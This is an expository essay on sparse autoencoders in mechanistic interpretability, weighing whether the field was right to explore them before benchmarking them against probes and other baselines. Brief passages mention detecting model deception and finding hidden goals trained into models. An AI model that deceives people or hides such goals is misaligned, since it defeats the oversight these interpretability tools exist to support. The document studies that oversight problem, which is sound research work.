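# Was It Reasonable to Explore Sparse Autoencoders Before Testing Them on Downstream Tasks?

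## What a sparse autoencoder is and what counts as a test of one

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal activity of a larger neural network as a short list of active units. Researchers hope that each unit stands for one concept a person can name, such as French text or legal language. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of what neural networks compute internally, began applying SAEs to language models in 2022 and 2023, and by 2024 SAEs were the field's most popular tool. Few of those researchers checked whether SAEs did any practical job better than simpler methods. Most of the strong comparisons were published in 2025, and many were unfavorable to SAEs. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) announced that their interpretability team at Google DeepMind was giving SAE research a lower priority.

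People still disagree about whether exploring SAEs first and testing them later was a mistake or a reasonable choice that produced less than they had hoped. Much of the disagreement is about what "testing" means, because people expected SAEs to do several quite different things.

### More concepts than neurons

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and each of its layers computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. In some parts of the network each number is the output of one neuron, so one way to interpret the model is to look at which texts make each neuron fire. This sometimes works in image networks, where researchers have found neurons that respond to curves and little else. It mostly fails in language models because a typical neuron fires for several unrelated things, a property called polysemanticity.

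*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) offered the explanation that most SAE work builds on. Suppose that a model represents each concept as a direction in the space of activations, and that the activation for a text is the sum of the directions of the concepts present, each scaled by how strongly it is present. A space with *n* dimensions has room for only *n* directions at right angles to each other, but the number that can be *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with *n*. If a network can tolerate some interference, it can therefore represent many more concepts than it has neurons, which Elhage and colleagues called superposition. The interference arises because when one concept is active, others whose directions overlap with it look slightly active too. It does less harm when each concept is rarer.

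"Toy Models of Superposition" showed superposition in tiny networks that had to store five artificial features in two dimensions. When all the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in opposite pairs. At 90% it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

Elhage and colleagues said it was very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks, and the question is still not settled. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), calls superposition in large language models a hypothesis. Polysemantic neurons can appear even when a network has no more features than neurons, and methods like SAEs can find readable directions where there is no superposition. Readable output from an SAE is therefore only weak evidence for the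 theory behind it. *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models* (Deng, Tao and Benton, 2023) provided some early direct evidence. It built metrics that could distinguish sparse sums of directions from other kinds of data, and found that such sums fitted real activations significantly better than control data. That supports the premise but leaves open whether it has a practical use.

### The network and its loss

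If activations really are sums of a few directions out of a very large set, one can try to recover the set. An SAE does this with two steps, which Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*, give in their standard form. Write $h$ for an activation with $d$ numbers, and give the SAE $m$ units, called latents, with $m$ much larger than $d$. The encoder computes how strongly each latent is active:

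$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}\,h + b_{enc})$$

Here $W_{enc}$ is a matrix of learned weights, $b_{enc}$ is a list of learned offsets, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The decoder then tries to rebuild the activation from those strengths:

$$\hat{h} = W_{dec}\,z + b_{dec}$$

Each column of $W_{dec}$ is a direction that belongs to one latent, and the full set of columns is the dictionary. Training adjusts all the weights, over a very large number of activations, to lower the loss

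$$L = \lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a constant $\lambda$ times the sum of the latents' strengths, which pushes most of them to zero. Without it, an SAE with more latents than dimensions could copy its input without separating anything. Whoever trains the SAE chooses $\lambda$, and a higher value gives fewer active latents but a less accurate reconstruction.

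The penalty applies to the latents' strengths because the number of active latents, though more natural to penalise, has a slope of zero almost everywhere and so gives gradient descent no signal. People training SAEs usually hold the decoder columns at length one. Otherwise the SAE could reduce the penalty without switching any latents off, by shrinking every strength and lengthening every column to match. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) instead controls sparsity directly, by keeping only the *k* most active latents for each input.

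For example, two neurons can represent five concepts as directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon, with French at 0°, legal language at 72°, cooking at 144°, computer code at 216° and sarcasm at 288°. As pairs of neuron values, these directions are (1, 0), (0.31, 0.95), (−0.81, 0.59), (−0.81, −0.59) and (0.31, −0.95). The first neuron is polysemantic because it has the value 0.31 for both legal language and sarcasm.

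Suppose an SAE has five latents whose decoder columns are these five directions. Its encoder takes the dot product of the activation with each direction, multiplies by 1.5, subtracts 0.5 and applies ReLU, and $\lambda$ is 0.1. A text with only legal language, at strength 1, gives the activation (0.31, 0.95). The dot product is 1 with the legal direction, 0.31 with French and cooking, and −0.81 with the other two. The legal latent is therefore 1.5 − 0.5 = 1. French and cooking come to about −0.04 and the other two are lower, so ReLU sets all four to zero. The decoder returns (0.31, 0.95), which matches the activation, so the loss is just the penalty, 0.1. If the encoder used the plain dot products, the French and cooking latents would also be active, at 0.31 each, and the loss would be about 0.2.

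The method works as intended here, but the same example shows two ways in which the correct values may not give the lowest loss. First, if the legal latent had a value of 0.95 instead of 1, the error would rise to 0.0025 and the penalty would fall to 0.095, for a slightly lower total of 0.0975. Training with this penalty therefore understates how strongly concepts are present, an effect known as shrinkage.

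The other gap is more serious. For a French legal text with both concepts at strength 1, the activation is (1.31, 0.95), and the correct reading, 1 for French and 1 for legal, incurs a penalty of 0.2. If the dictionary also had a sixth latent halfway between the two, at 36°, that latent alone could rebuild the activation perfectly at strength 1.62, with a penalty of 0.16. If French legal texts are common and the encoder can pick them out, training can lower the loss by giving them their own latent. It is unclear whether "French legal text" is then one concept or two.

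### No answer key

Engineers choose how a language model learns, but the concepts it uses emerge from training unlabelled, so nobody can look them up. The definition of a feature is also loose. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions and leaned towards "a property that a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron to", which no one can check by inspecting the model at hand.

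Sparse methods can provably recover a hidden dictionary when its directions are close enough to perpendicular, but Barez and colleagues think this condition probably fails in large language models, where several different sparse combinations may rebuild the same activation equally well. In practice, two SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting points often share fewer than half their latents. Smith and colleagues say it is unclear to them whether "true concepts" exist in a model.

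Researchers can partly get round this by planting known features in a toy model and checking whether an SAE finds them, or by using a real model on a task whose inner workings someone has already mapped. *SAGE* (Venhoff, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) points out that results on toy models may not generalise, and that mapped tasks are available for only a few models.

So people mostly scored SAEs on what they could measure. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) has a list of the substitutes in use, among them reconstruction error, the number of active latents, the number of latents that ever fire, the change in the model's predictions when the reconstruction replaces the real activation, and how readable the latents are. All of these are internal metrics, in the sense that one cannot even state them without an SAE or something like it. (Shu and colleagues draw the line elsewhere, and count readability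 among their "functional" metrics.)

Smith and colleagues define a downstream task as one that a person can describe "without making any reference to interpretability", such as flagging harmful requests to a chatbot. Such a task has right and wrong answers, and other methods can attempt it too, so researchers can compare a sparse autoencoder with a baseline. A baseline is a simpler method, or one that takes fewer resources, applied to the same task. Without one, a good score could simply mean that the task was easy. The usual baseline for flagging is a linear probe, a linear classifier trained on the model's activations with labelled examples.

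Internal metrics have some value, since an SAE with terrible reconstruction is unlikely to be good for much. But it is hard to infer from them how useful an SAE will be. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), DeepMind's team looks back on its own SAE work and cannot say what a lower but still non-zero error means, or how low it would have to be. Barez and colleagues report that better reconstruction at a given sparsity does not reliably improve downstream performance.

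Downstream tasks can also mislead. The DeepMind essay gives the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions ("I should lie now"), which could score perfectly on a benchmark and still miss real deception.

### Five claims, five tests

People have made at least five claims about SAEs at different times. One is about steering, which means changing a model's behaviour by adding a direction to its activations.

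| Claim | A test of it | What to compare with |
|---|---|---|
| People can read the latents | Describe a latent from the texts that activate it, then use the description to predict which new texts will | Single neurons, other ways of splitting activations |
| The dictionary is a complete list of the model's concepts | Run the model on reconstructions and measure the damage; retrain from another random start and look for the same latents | The untouched model; the first dictionary |
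| SAEs detect a chosen concept better | Classify labelled texts, including kinds that were absent from training | Linear probes, asking a language model |
| SAEs steer better | Push the output towards a concept and score whether it stays fluent and on topic | Prompting, fine-tuning, directions from labelled examples |
| SAEs turn up concepts nobody was looking for | Find a goal that someone has hidden in a model, or what predicts an outcome in a dataset | Other methods that need no concept named in advance |

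Much of the early case for sparse autoencoders rested on readability. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, reported that their latents scored as more readable than the output of comparable methods. They also hoped for a step towards "enumerative safety", a complete list of a model's features that would guarantee it will not do dangerous things such as deceive people. Completeness is a very different standard from readability, because a dictionary could hold ten thousand perfectly clear latents and lack the one for deception. It is also the claim most affected by the lack of a known list of the model's features to check against. A test can show that a dictionary is incomplete, but it's hard to see what would confirm that it is complete.

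There was reason from the start to expect SAEs to do poorly at detection. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, note that a reconstruction holds strictly less information about a text than the original activation. A probe trained on the original activation with plenty of labelled examples should therefore be hard to beat. An SAE has a better chance when labels are few or when the new texts differ from the training texts. Smith and colleagues expected this advantage because a classifier built on a few clean latents should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in the training data. Comparing the methods only on ordinary data would have been an unfair and not very informative test of that idea.

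Before comparing steering with other methods, researchers should check that changing a latent has the intended effect. Barez and colleagues suggest asking whether removing a latent removes its concept from the output, whether activating it alone produces the concept, and whether it changes anything else. Even if a latent passes these tests, steering with it can work less well than adding a sentence to the prompt.

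Bad results on other uses of sparse autoencoders do the least to weaken the claim that they help discover unknown concepts. Peng and colleagues separate tasks where the concept is an input ("does this text mention dogs?") from tasks where it is the output ("what predicts whether people click on a headline?"). A linear probe can't do the second kind, because someone has to name the concept before training the probe. Discovery can still be a downstream task. The DeepMind essay describes an exercise in which researchers trained a hidden goal into a model, and colleagues who didn't know the goal tried to find it.

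The distinction seems right, but applying it to work from 2023 requires care. Peng and colleagues drew it after the negative results, and one of their two main positive examples is Movva's own work. Cunningham and colleagues had listed "targeted model editing", which starts from a concept someone has already chosen, among the uses they hoped for. Poor results on detection and steering did count against part of what people had promised.

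### What the bet was

It is fair to judge a bet by the odds at the time. Paying one dollar for an even chance of winning five is a good bet, even if you lose. Likewise, the disappointing comparisons of 2025 cannot show on their own that the choices of 2023 were bad.

However, what people knew depended partly on what they chose to find out. A researcher who could have run an informative test in a few weeks, but didn't, has only a weak excuse for not knowing the result. So the information available at a given moment has to include whatever a quick test would have revealed.

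"The bet" also runs together three decisions, and a person could defend one of them and reject another:

- *Starting*, in 2022 and 2023. The theory was plausible, single neurons had proved hard to read, and the cost was low. Cunningham and colleagues put the computing cost of their SAEs at orders of magnitude below that of training the models themselves.
- *Scaling up*, mostly in 2024, to much larger dictionaries and the biggest models. This cost far more, in computing and in people's time. Smith and colleagues think the field's large investment was most justified by the hope that SAEs would transform everything else in interpretability, which is a bet on a large but uncertain prize.
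- *Continuing without tests*, while the scaling went on. The alternative here was to keep working on SAEs and run comparisons alongside, so a defence has to show that the comparisons would have cost too much or taught too little.

For each decision, the question is whether going ahead without comparisons had a better expected return than running them first, given what people knew or could easily have learned. The time the comparisons would have taken counts against running them.

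DeepMind's team says it made "significant tactical errors" in its 2024 work and would have moved much faster if it had measured progress on downstream tasks. The team wrote that after it knew how the comparisons had come out, so it is weaker evidence about the odds beforehand than it looks. The same essay's account of what the team knew at the time is more useful. The team had taken up SAEs as a possible way to get a readable version of any activation, and in the six months after Anthropic's main SAE paper of October 2023, it did not feel it had learned much either way about whether SAEs would work for this.

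## 2022 and 2023: the first results and what people expected of them

Work by three teams, published in December 2022, September 2023 and October 2023, made SAEs popular for language models. All three teams used small models and mostly wanted to know whether the method could find readable directions at all. They also compared SAEs with alternatives, but their choice of alternatives limits what the results could show.

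### Artificial data with a known answer

The earliest of the three was *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, an interim report posted by Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge of Conjecture, an AI safety start-up. They began with artificial data so that they would know which directions the SAE should find. They drew a set of random directions, twice as many as the space had dimensions, and made each data point by adding up a few of them at random strengths. To make the data more like real activations, they made some directions more common than others and some likely to occur together. Then they trained an SAE on the data points alone and checked whether its decoder columns matched the original directions.

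For each planted direction, the team found the decoder column with the highest cosine similarity (1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones), then averaged these similarities. With a suitable sparsity penalty, the SAE recovered almost all of the directions. This slightly surprised the team, who had thought that an SAE might rebuild the data well using the wrong directions. This happened when the penalty was too weak, but the penalties that worked spanned almost a factor of ten, and SAEs with dictionaries up to eight times larger than necessary still recovered nearly all of the directions.

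A real language model has no planted directions, so the team needed signs of success that they could check without knowing the true features. On the artificial data, they had found three such signs of good settings: latents started to "die" (never activate) once the dictionary was too large, the loss stayed flat over a range of penalties, and dictionaries of different sizes learned similar directions. The team then trained SAEs on a six-layer transformer (the standard type of language model) and mostly did not find these signs. No latents died even in the largest dictionaries, and dictionaries of different sizes often learned quite different directions, so the team could not tell whether they had found the model's features.

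They also reported "very weak, tentative evidence" that their model, whose activations had only 256 numbers, represented more than 100,000 features. They worried that, if this was right, extracting the features of a large model could take more compute than training it. Sharkey later regretted giving the 100,000 figure because he thought many people had read too much into it, and he strongly suspected that the SAEs behind it were undertrained.

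The team asked whether to continue, given that their aim was AI safety. The one reason they considered for stopping was that the method might always be too expensive to use on the most capable models. They did not discuss whether a simpler method might do the same jobs.

They had published early so that others could build on unfinished results, and this seems to have worked. Other researchers posted replications in June 2023, and Sharkey supervised the project that became the second of the three founding works. He later estimated that the report had advanced the field by 0.1 to 4 months.

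### Readable latents in public models

Cunningham and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, two small, publicly available language models. They mostly used the residual stream, the running total that each layer of a transformer reads and adds to. It has 512 numbers per token in the smaller model and 1,024 in the larger. One training run took less than an hour on a single GPU.

To score readability, they used an automated method that OpenAI researchers had introduced earlier in 2023. GPT-4 writes a description of a latent from five text fragments that strongly activate it. GPT-3.5 then uses only that description to predict how active the latent will be on ten other fragments, five that activate it strongly and five picked at random. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity. The scores were modest in absolute terms. Of the first five latents in one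 dictionary, the best scored 0.57. A latent that GPT-4 described as "legal terms and court case references" scored 0.19, and one described as "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11, slightly worse than chance.

The comparison with other methods was more encouraging. Cunningham and colleagues scored 150 directions from a dictionary with twice as many latents as dimensions, and 150 from each of four alternatives:

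- the individual dimensions of the residual stream
- random directions
- principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the perpendicular directions along which the activations vary most
- independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for directions along which the activations are as far as possible from a bell curve

The SAE latents were far more readable than the alternatives in the early layers, but by layer 4 they were about level with ICA, and in the final layer they were barely better than the alternatives. The team suggested that the scoring method might be at fault, since it uses only the text that activates a latent, while late latents may be easier to explain by their effect on the output. They also raised the possibility that SAEs work less well in late layers. The first explanation is plausible, but their data can't distinguish between the two.

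In an appendix, dictionaries with *fewer* latents than the layer had dimensions were about as readable as the larger ones. This fits awkwardly with the theory that SAEs are readable because they separate more concepts than there are dimensions, since a dictionary this small should have lost much of that advantage. Some of the readability probably has another source, perhaps sparsity itself.

They also ran a causal test, which asked how much of the model's internal state they had to change to change its answer. Given "Then, Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to", the model should continue with "Bob". The test has four steps:

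1. Run the model on a second version of the sentence, with "Vanessa" in place of "Bob", and record the latents at layer 11 of Pythia-410M.
2. Run it on the original sentence, but replace the values of a few latents with those recorded from the second version.
3. Measure how far the resulting predictions are from the predictions for the "Vanessa" sentence, using KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical.
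4. Replace more latents and repeat.

SAE latents brought the predictions within a given distance of the target with fewer replacements, and smaller changes to the activations, than PCA did. They also did better than a dictionary trained without the sparsity penalty. This comparison used a task the model performs, and it is the closest any of the three works came to a downstream test. But anyone who only wanted the model to answer "Vanessa" could copy over the whole activation and match the target exactly. Needing few replacements matters for finding which parts of the model are responsible, so the test still measures a kind of interpretability.

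Cunningham and colleagues were open about how much the SAEs missed. When they replaced the activations in layer 2 of Pythia-70M with the SAE's reconstruction, the model's perplexity rose from 25 to 40. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens the model is choosing between, so this is a large drop in performance from changing a single layer.

### Anthropic's one-layer model

The paper that attracted the most attention was *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), which described SAEs trained on a one-layer transformer. Anthropic's interpretability team had included a short research note on dictionary learning in *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023), and published the full results in this paper in October.

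The team had first spent a long time on a different approach, which was to train language models that have no superposition in the first place. They gave it up because neurons stayed polysemantic even when only one was active at a time, and a small calculation shows why. Suppose that a model has one neuron, which is either on or off, and that there are four equally common contexts, A, B, C and D, each followed by its own token. If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts perfectly a quarter of the time and otherwise has to guess among three tokens. Its average loss is

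$$\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.82$$

If the neuron fires for both A and B, the model always has to guess between two tokens, and the loss is

$$\ln 2 \approx 0.69$$

Training therefore favors the neuron with two meanings. The team had tried the main alternative to SAEs and had a reason for dropping it, which is relevant to whether exploring SAEs was reasonable.

The model had 512 neurons, and the dictionaries ranged from 512 to 131,072 latents. Most of the analysis used one with 4,096, trained on 8 billion activations. Adam Jermyn, one of the authors, scored latents and neurons on a scale up to 14 without knowing which were which. He scored 412 samples, each from a different part of a latent's or neuron's range of activity, so that those that made sense only at their strongest activations would lose points. The median latent scored 12 and the median neuron scored 0, which meant that he couldn't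 form any hypothesis about it. Claude, used as an automated scorer, also predicted the latents' activity better than the neurons'.

The team then examined a few latents closely. One responded to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the tokens in the training text but 81% of the tokens that activated this latent, and 98% of those that activated it strongly. No single neuron responded to Arabic script in this way, and the most similar one responded to a mixture of non-English languages. Removing the latent made the model worse at predicting Arabic script. When the team fixed a latent at a high value and generated text with the model, the text matched their interpretation of the latent.

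These tests of cause and effect are stronger evidence than readability scores. An SAE is trained only on activations, not on what the rest of the model does with them, so sensible effects on the output can't come from the training objective. But the team picked these examples partly because they were easy to check. They compared the Arabic latent with a simple formula that recognised Arabic from its characters. The comparison supports their claim about readability, but it doesn't show whether SAEs are useful detectors, because the formula can already find Arabic text without one.

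On completeness, the team reported that replacing the layer's output with the reconstruction from the 4,096 latents did 21% as much damage to the model's predictions as deleting the layer. By this measure, the latents recovered 79% of the layer's contribution, and the largest dictionary recovered 94.5%. The team called these figures overestimates because a model with a deleted layer is an especially weak baseline. In quick experiments whose data they left out, they had also found that a transformer trained from scratch with a much smaller layer could reach similarly high percentages. The 79% is much less impressive when compared with that result.

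Neel Nanda, an outside researcher whom Anthropic had invited to comment, replicated the main results on another one-layer model and released his SAEs and code. A significant fraction of his latents were readable. But more than half of all the latents fired very rarely, and nearly all of these had encoder weights pointing in the same direction, which he could not interpret.

### Which comparisons they ran

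| Comparison | Conjecture | Cunningham and colleagues | Bricken and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known right answer | Yes, on artificial data | No | Only in preliminary work |
| Single neurons or dimensions | No | Yes | Yes |
| Random directions, PCA, ICA | No | Yes | No |
| Network with random weights | No | No | Yes |
| Causal test | No | Yes, against PCA | Yes, without a rival method |
| Downstream task against a baseline | No | No | No |

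The early work did have some baselines. The two 2023 papers both claimed that SAE latents were more readable than the alternatives, and both tested this. But neither compared SAEs with linear probes for detection or with prompting for steering.

The early papers used baselines of uneven strength. Anthropic mainly compared SAE features with neurons, which people already knew were hard to interpret. Since ICA did about as well as SAEs in the later layers of Pythia-70M, a stronger baseline might have narrowed the gap Anthropic found, although the layers and models were different.

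The most informative comparison in the table is with the network with random weights. Activations reflect both the text and what the model does with it, so an SAE could produce readable latents just because text has readable patterns. To check, Bricken and colleagues shuffled the entries of each weight matrix in their trained model and trained an SAE on the result. Shuffling destroys what the model has learned but keeps the same set of weights. Many of the new SAE's latents fired on a single token, such as "file" or "nature", and the researchers couldn't make much sense of the others. They concluded that the trained model had a richer structure than the text alone would give.

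An appendix complicates this, because latents from the shuffled model had a higher median automated readability score than those from the trained one. The team attributed this to the shuffled model having more latents that always fire on the same token, which are easy to describe. With these latents excluded, the trained model scored higher, and the shuffled model's remaining latents looked about as polysemantic as neurons. Jermyn also scored the trained model's latents higher, but his scale included points for sensible effects on the output, which a shuffled model can't produce.

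The explanation seems reasonable to me as far as it goes, but the result should have worried anyone planning to rely on automated scores. These scores were the only practical way to rate thousands of latents, and they were higher for an untrained model than for one trained on 100 billion tokens. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) later showed that the problem was wider, finding broadly similar quality metrics for random and trained models across sizes and layers.

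### A complete list of concepts

Most people who were excited about SAEs hoped for a complete list of a model's features, rather than a better detector of a single feature such as Arabic text. Cunningham and colleagues had called such a list an ambitious dream, and Elhage and colleagues had explained in 2022 why superposition was an obstacle to it.

Developers can test a model on a million prompts and see no deception, but the next prompt may trigger it. If they had a list of every feature the model can represent, they could look for the dangerous ones directly, including kinds of danger nobody had thought to test for. There are far too many possible activations to inspect, so they need to break activations into parts they can understand one at a time. Superposition rules out neurons as those parts, and researchers hoped latents could take their place.

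In *Interpretability Dreams* (May 2023), Olah, who led Anthropic's interpretability research, described the team's current work on superposition as a foundation for goals that would become possible once they had solved that problem.

Bricken and colleagues also listed more modest uses. They wrote that a good dictionary would let people monitor a network for a particular feature, change its behavior predictably, or show that it was using a certain property of its input. The first two are downstream tasks, or close to it, and people could already attempt them with other methods.

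Their results gave mixed support to the idea of a complete list. The smallest dictionary had one latent for base64, a way of writing computer data as ordinary letters and digits. The dictionary with 4,096 latents had three, and the one with 16,384 had many more. The team called this feature splitting. They leaned towards the view that there is a true set of features and larger dictionaries represent it at a finer resolution, but they also said the "correct number of features" might not be well defined. If it isn't, it's hard to say what a complete list would contain.

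Splitting also produced the best early example of discovery. One of the three base64 latents followed no obvious rule, but on closer inspection it seemed to respond to base64 strings that encode readable text rather than other data. Nobody was looking for that distinction, so nobody would have trained a linear probe for it. This is only one case in a tiny model, but the strongest later argument for SAEs was that they could produce this kind of result.

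Bricken and colleagues wanted to scale up next. They estimated that an SAE for a layer of 10,000 neurons, with 100 latents per neuron, would have about 20 billion parameters and might cost more to train than the original model. They saw a "silver lining" in that much of the remaining work looked like a large engineering problem, which frontier AI companies are good at solving.

In the same list of future work, they wrote that they were "wandering in the dark" to some extent, with no systematic way to tell whether the features they extracted were good. They had long looked for a single number to guide them and found nothing satisfactory. A downstream task would have given them some outside signal before they spent much more on scaling up, though not a complete measure of quality, since a dictionary can be good for one purpose and bad for another.

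### What the skeptics asked for

Some people were already asking for that kind of signal. In February 2023, before either of the two SAE papers that year, Stephen Casper, a doctoral student at MIT, published *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence*, a series of posts about the whole field. He argued that researchers should judge interpretability tools by whether they help engineers with practical problems, and that the field relied too much on intuition and hand-picked examples. He wanted benchmarks on which tools could compete, such as finding a flaw that someone had deliberately planted in a network. (In May 2024 he would go further and put probabilities on what the next big SAE paper would achieve.)

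In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, published in August 2023, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie attacked the reasons for doing interpretability research at all. He argued that, for most of the ways interpretability was supposed to make AI safer, other methods would probably work better. He also doubted that anyone could list all of a model's features.

Unlike those two critics, the participants in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, an online dialogue from late 2023, were responding to Anthropic's October results. One of them opened by saying that the field's work was not yet useful and seemed very far from it, and that there was no plausible account of how it would catch a deceptive model. But the same participant said the dictionary learning results had improved their view of the field, and still called it "a reasonable bet to put some resources in".

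This position allows more exploration than "test first" might suggest. The skeptic was happy to support interpretability while it was still losing to other methods, and compared this to industrial policy, where a government supports an industry that is not yet competitive. But the support was conditional, because "we do actually care about the final comparison". The skeptic wanted researchers to try to do something useful and compare their results with other methods as they went. A research program needed either a task on which its performance improved over time or a clear argument that it would eventually be useful, and the skeptic worried about programs that had neither.

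A participant more favorable to the field agreed that interpretability was not currently useful in practice, but disagreed about how much this mattered. They thought it could be enough for research to look promising and get some feedback from reality, even if nobody could say exactly where it would lead. They saw promise because models turned out to have some structure that people could understand, when they could have been a complete mess inside.

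The favorable participant suggested that current explanations might be poor because of superposition, and that really good SAEs could fix this. One skeptic replied that this argument is coherent but needs a different justification, which I think was the skeptics' better point. Good current results would themselves be a reason for optimism, but if the results are bad and SAEs are supposed to improve them, someone has to argue separately that SAEs will work.

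They also disagreed about how good an explanation has to be. Researchers can replace a model with their explanation of it and measure how much of its performance remains, relative to a crude predictor based on word frequencies. One participant estimated that keeping less than 98% of GPT-4's performance would leave something no better than GPT-3.5, but said the numbers needed checking. An explanation that captures 90% might then cover only what weaker models could already do, and leave out the abilities that make a stronger model dangerous. On this view, a useful explanation needs to capture about 99%.

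The favorable participant doubted this, because much of the difference between the two models might come from a few important places, which researchers could explain without explaining everything. But that argument applies only to explaining particular behaviors. The same participant was "fairly pessimistic" about listing every feature to rule out deception, and thought that it would need something like 99.9%. Anthropic's best dictionary had recovered 94.5% of one layer's contribution, on an easier measure, in a model with only one layer.

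By the end of 2023, even a defender of the field doubted the most ambitious reason for building SAEs, and both sides wanted work on practical tasks. The defender was already suggesting that junior researchers try to explain why models refuse requests or make things up, and then use the explanation to change that behavior. The skeptical side recommended either doing something immediately useful or testing whether the ambitious hopes could work at all, and gave both priority over taking "mediocre-quality results" to bigger models.

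## The tests that could have been run in 2023, and what they would have cost

At the end of 2023, almost everything a team needed to test SAEs on practical tasks was public, including labelled datasets, simpler methods to compare against, code and a few trained SAEs. Students came close to running the full comparison that year, and one ran a small part of it.

### Two student projects

The larger project came out of the summer 2023 round of SERI MATS, a program that pairs people new to AI safety research with mentors. As they describe in *Evaluating hidden directions on the utility dataset* (2023), the students looked for the direction that represents how pleasant a situation is inside Llama-2-7b-chat, a chat model with seven billion parameters. Their data were pairs of short descriptions, with a label for the more pleasant one. (Forgetting your mask on a trip to the pet store is better than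 forgetting it on a trip to a nursing home.) They compared seven ways of finding the direction:

- the weights of a linear probe
- the difference between the average activations of the more and the less pleasant descriptions, known as the difference of class means
- PCA on the activations
- PCA on the differences within each pair
- k-means, which sorts unlabelled activations into clusters
- the activation for "Love" minus the activation for "Hate", which needs no training data
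- random directions

They tested these directions in three ways. The first was detection, where the linear probe picked the more pleasant description about 83% of the time, "Love" minus "Hate" about 78%, and random directions about 60%. To test steering, they added each direction to the activations while the model continued a text, then measured the continuation's sentiment with a separate classifier and its fluency with perplexity. Most directions worked, but the linear probe's did significantly worse than the others in later layers. To test removal, they deleted the direction from the activations and trained a new classifier to see whether it could still recover the concept. Deleting the difference of class means worked about as well as LEACE, a 2023 method for erasing concepts, while deleting the linear probe's direction made no visible difference.

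The method that won at detection therefore lost at the other two tasks, and the students concluded that a direction needs to pass all three tests before anyone trusts it. They did not include SAEs because, as one of them explained in a 2025 comment on the DeepMind team's post, SAEs were only just emerging at the time. The commenter also said the results had ended up as a single figure in the paper on representation engineering and, in hindsight, probably deserved more attention.

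In November 2023, six weeks after Anthropic's paper, a student with the same mentor, Dan Hendrycks, tested SAEs on sentiment classification in the post *Classifying representations of sparse autoencoders (SAEs)*. The student ran Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M on short film reviews, using the SAEs that Cunningham and colleagues had released for those models. One classifier was trained on the raw activations and another on the SAE latents to tell positive reviews from negative ones. The classifier trained on latents did consistently worse.

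A reader who tried the code noticed that the classifier on the early layers' latents did badly even on its own training data, which is odd because a classifier with so many inputs can usually fit about 1,000 examples. In layer 2 the same two latents were active on every review, so the classifier had only two numbers to work with. In the last layers hundreds of latents were active, but the raw activations still gave better results. The early-layer results show that this SAE had no latent for sentiment there, but they are weak evidence about whether a better SAE would have had one.

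Because of the negative result, the student did not test steering or removal. This may have been a mistake, since the earlier project had found that detection scores don't predict how well steering or removal works.

### Controls

A full protocol would have started with controls, which are dictionaries that should do worse than an SAE if the SAE has found something the model uses. Cunningham et al. and Bricken et al. had together already run most of these controls, but each ran only some, and both used them mostly to compare readability.

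Two changes would have made these controls more useful. The first is to give every method the same amount of data. Cunningham and colleagues used as many activations for PCA as for their SAEs, but only about 4 million for ICA because it was slower to converge. ICA still matched the SAE by layer 4, and with more data it might have done so at an earlier layer.

The second change is to run the same controls on the practical tasks. Suppose latents from the trained network detect spam well, but latents from a network with shuffled weights detect it just as well. Then the SAE is only picking up which words are in the message, and a word list might be enough. A random dictionary, in which the decoder columns stay at random values and only the encoder learns, would show how much of a good score comes from having thousands of sparse numbers to choose from.

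### Detection

Most of the data for a detection test already existed in 2023. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest later test, which uses 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a sentence is grammatical, whether a person is a politician, or whether a sentence contains the phrase "living room". By the author's count, 83 of these tasks come from works dated 2023 or earlier, and 53 come from two papers that were public in 2023.

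The method was available as well. In a sparse probe, a classifier uses only a few of the available units. Wes Gurnee and colleagues had published work on sparse probes for neurons in 2023, so a team only had to replace the neurons with latents. Kantamneni and colleagues did it like this:

1. Run the model on each text and record the activation at the last token.
2. Pass the activation through the SAE to get the latents.
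3. For each latent, work out how much its average value differs between the training texts with the concept and those without it, and keep the *k* latents with the largest difference.
4. Train a logistic regression classifier on those *k* latents.
5. Train baselines on the raw activations from the same texts.

Step 3 ranks the latents by $|\mu_i^{+}-\mu_i^{-}|$, where $\mu_i^{+}$ is the average strength of latent $i$ on the texts with the concept and $\mu_i^{-}$ is its average strength on the texts without it.

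They scored each classifier by its AUC, the chance that it gives a higher score to a random text with the concept than to a random text without it. Guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect classifier gets 1. A team running a 2023 version would also want to count the active latents and compare scores on the training data, since those two checks explained the film-review result within one comment thread.

The more interesting test uses shifted data, where the test texts differ in kind from the training texts, because people had expected SAEs to have an advantage there. Kantamneni and colleagues used eight such test sets, two of which already existed. In one kind of test, they trained on the names of historical figures and tested on the names of cartoon characters. In another, they trained on English text and tested on a translation. A team could have made both in 2023 at little cost.

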